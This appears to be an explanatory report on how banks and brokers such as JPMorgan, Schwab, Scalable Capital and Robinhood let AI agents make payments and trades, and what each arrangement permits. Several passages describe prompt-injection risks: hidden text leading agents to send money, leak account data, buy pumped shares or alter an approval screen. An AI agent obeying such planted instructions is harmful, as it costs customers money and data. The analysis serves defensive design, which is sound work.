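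The security case for blocking agents is still weaker for cards than for passwords. A card number doesn't open the account or show its history, and the customer can dispute a charge before paying it. JPMorgan accepts card numbers typed by people on millions of websites, some of them badly run. Its better argument is that it can't price the risk until it can tell agents' purchases from people's, and it can't do that reliably with an ordinary card number.

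PYMNTS reports that Stripe, the payments company behind the Link wallet, uses one-time virtual cards for agents' purchases. Because each card number works only once, a thief gains little by stealing it. But merchants say these cards count as commercial cards and cost them more to accept. If the fee were one percentage point higher, a shop would pay an extra $3 on a $300 purchase, and shops with thin margins might prefer to turn agents away.

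Returns are another problem. In American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce*, a JPMorgan Payments executive said that if a customer asks for the cheapest iPhone in silver and the agent buys a blue one, the merchant would bear the cost, based on what the customer intended. The executive acknowledged that the answer would not always be the same. Charging the merchant seems harsh if it shipped the phone that was ordered and never received the customer's instruction. Shops have a strong interest in seeing the customer's mandate before they accept orders from agents.

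On 7 December, The Information reported that JPMorgan was in talks with leading technology companies to integrate its cards with their AI agents. This would let the agents buy things for Chase cardholders, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026). The talks could still fail, and the terms that matter most to a customer, such as spending limits and approvals, had not been settled.

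If the talks succeed, they will end a position the bank took in October. Cohen (2026) reports in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* that a spokeswoman told CNBC the bank was blocking external agents from acting for retail customers. That statement was broader than the one on credentials that Hong obtained, and it covers an agent that buys groceries with a customer's Chase card.

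But an integration would be consistent with what Dimon said, since he refused to admit "just any" agent and said that the bank was building tools. JPMorgan would choose the companies, and their agents would presumably use something other than a number the customer typed in. The November block and the December talks are compatible for the same reason. The block also strengthens the bank's position in the negotiations, because an AI company has little reason to accept JPMorgan's terms for a safer connection while customers can hand over their card numbers.

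JPMorgan was also working on payments by agents elsewhere in its business. Before Dimon's remark, J.P. Morgan had announced an agreement to provide payments for Mirakl, whose software helps merchants sell through AI agents. In November, Hyundai's credit card company reported success in a blockchain payments partnership with Kinexys, a JPMorgan business, that tested agents' ability to pay (PYMNTS, *Hyundai Card and JPMorgan Test AI Agents’ Payments Abilities*, 2026). Neither project gave an outside agent access to a Chase customer's money, but they make it hard to argue that the bank opposed payments by agents until December.

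Commercial pressure probably helps explain the timing. Blocking agents can help JPMorgan keep deposits, but it loses the bank card business. A bank earns a fee when a customer uses its card, and more if the customer pays interest on the balance. PYMNTS found that 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent lines up a $300 purchase. Those whose Chase card doesn't work will pick another bank's, and may never switch back.

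The talks are therefore weak evidence of whether JPMorgan would let an agent move savings to another bank. A bank protecting its deposits would open cards to agents first, but so would a cautious bank, because cards already have tokens, limits and a procedure for disputes.

### Schwab, Scalable Capital and Robinhood

Brokers have gone further than most banks in letting customers connect outside AI models. Schwab, Scalable Capital and Robinhood differ in what they allow the models to do and in who approves it.

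Schwab uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A company that uses it runs an MCP server, which gives an AI model a list of functions, such as "show balance" or "list holdings". The model chooses a function and sends a request, and the server carries it out and returns the result. If the list has no function for sending money, a hidden instruction to send $3,000 to a stranger can't succeed, even if it misleads the model. This is the simplest form of the policy engine, a short list of permitted actions with no exceptions.

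Schwab's first trial let traders connect one AI model, and the company planned to add more clients and models in the following months, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*. Schwab controls how users prove their identity. Financial advisers have a separate connection to Anthropic's Claude, which Cohen reports is read-only.

AI access at Schwab may not be entirely read-only, though. Wurster also told analysts that some clients were trading through AI models and APIs, the interfaces that programs use to exchange requests, and that this was growing. He ruled out moving money, which doesn't necessarily rule out trades. *Equals Money limits MCP server access to data, not payments* (Faye, 2026) describes a clearer case. Equals Money, a financial technology company, lets customers retrieve data through its MCP server but not start payments.

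At Scalable Capital, chatbots can place trades that the user approves but can't withdraw money.

Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, gives agents the most freedom. Since May, its customers have been able to let outside agents trade shares and make credit card purchases without approving each transaction, Cohen reports. According to XOOMAR, a technology blog, the agent's money sits in a separate account, and customers can set hard spending limits and shut the agent off with one tap. Under Robinhood's terms, the user is responsible for "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent".

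| What goes wrong | Schwab's read-only connection | Scalable Capital | Robinhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses the wrong investment | It can't place the order | The user can refuse the order | The order goes through, up to the money in the agent's account |
| Hidden text tells the agent to send money to a criminal | It has no way to send money | It can't withdraw money | It can buy from the criminal's shop, up to the card limit |
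| Hidden text tells the agent to reveal account data | It can reveal what it has read | It can reveal what it has read | It can reveal what it has read |
| The user approves requests without reading them | There is nothing to approve | Bad trades go through | The spending limits still apply |

If an agent can trade, a criminal can still profit at customers' expense even when withdrawals are banned. Suppose a criminal buys a large holding in a tiny company at 50 cents a share and plants text on investment sites that makes agents recommend or buy the shares. Enough orders push the price to $2, the criminal sells, and the price collapses. The customers lose most of what they spent, even though money left their accounts only to pay for shares. Scalable Capital's approval step could prevent this if users were suspicious of a company they had never heard of. A Robinhood customer who had put $500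 in the agent's account could lose nearly all of it on such shares, but the rest of their savings would be safe.

Robinhood's arrangement is the most useful for someone who wants an agent to work unattended, and it is reasonable for money the customer can afford to lose. It would suit household bills less well, because a limit high enough to cover a $2,000 rent payment also lets a misled agent spend $2,000 at the wrong shop, unless the customer can restrict the agent to particular payees.

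### Careless approval

Asking the customer for approval works only if the customer reads the request. An agent that handles 30 purchases a month and asks about each one will usually be right, so the customer learns to approve requests without reading them. J.P. Morgan warns that company treasurers may do the same when cautious systems send them too many exceptions. In its invented example of good practice, a treasurer in London approves a currency trade in nine seconds, which may be long enough to check the amount but not to question the reasons for the trade.

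A person interviewed by J.P. Morgan suggested having the agent ask "Are you sure you want me to buy this?" for at least the first few purchases. Customers with a consistent pattern of purchases might later turn the question off. This would spare them pointless requests, but a criminal's payment could easily come after that. A safer version would drop the question only when the customer had already approved the shop and the amount was close to the usual one. The agent could then pay the monthly electricity bill without asking, but would always need approval to pay someone new.

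The approval request also has to come from the bank or broker. If Muse wrote the approval screen, hidden text that misled Muse might also change the payee's name on it. Even an accurate screen can fool people, because a criminal can register a company whose name differs from the electricity company's by one word. To help, the bank could show on the screen that the customer has never paid this company before, and hold a first payment for a day.

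A spending limit protects inattentive customers only if they can't override it with the same tap that approves an ordinary payment. If an agent with a $200 limit asks to pay $310 and one tap approves it, a customer who isn't reading the requests could exceed the limit without noticing. The customer should have to open the bank's own app, sign in and raise the limit there before the agent can try again.
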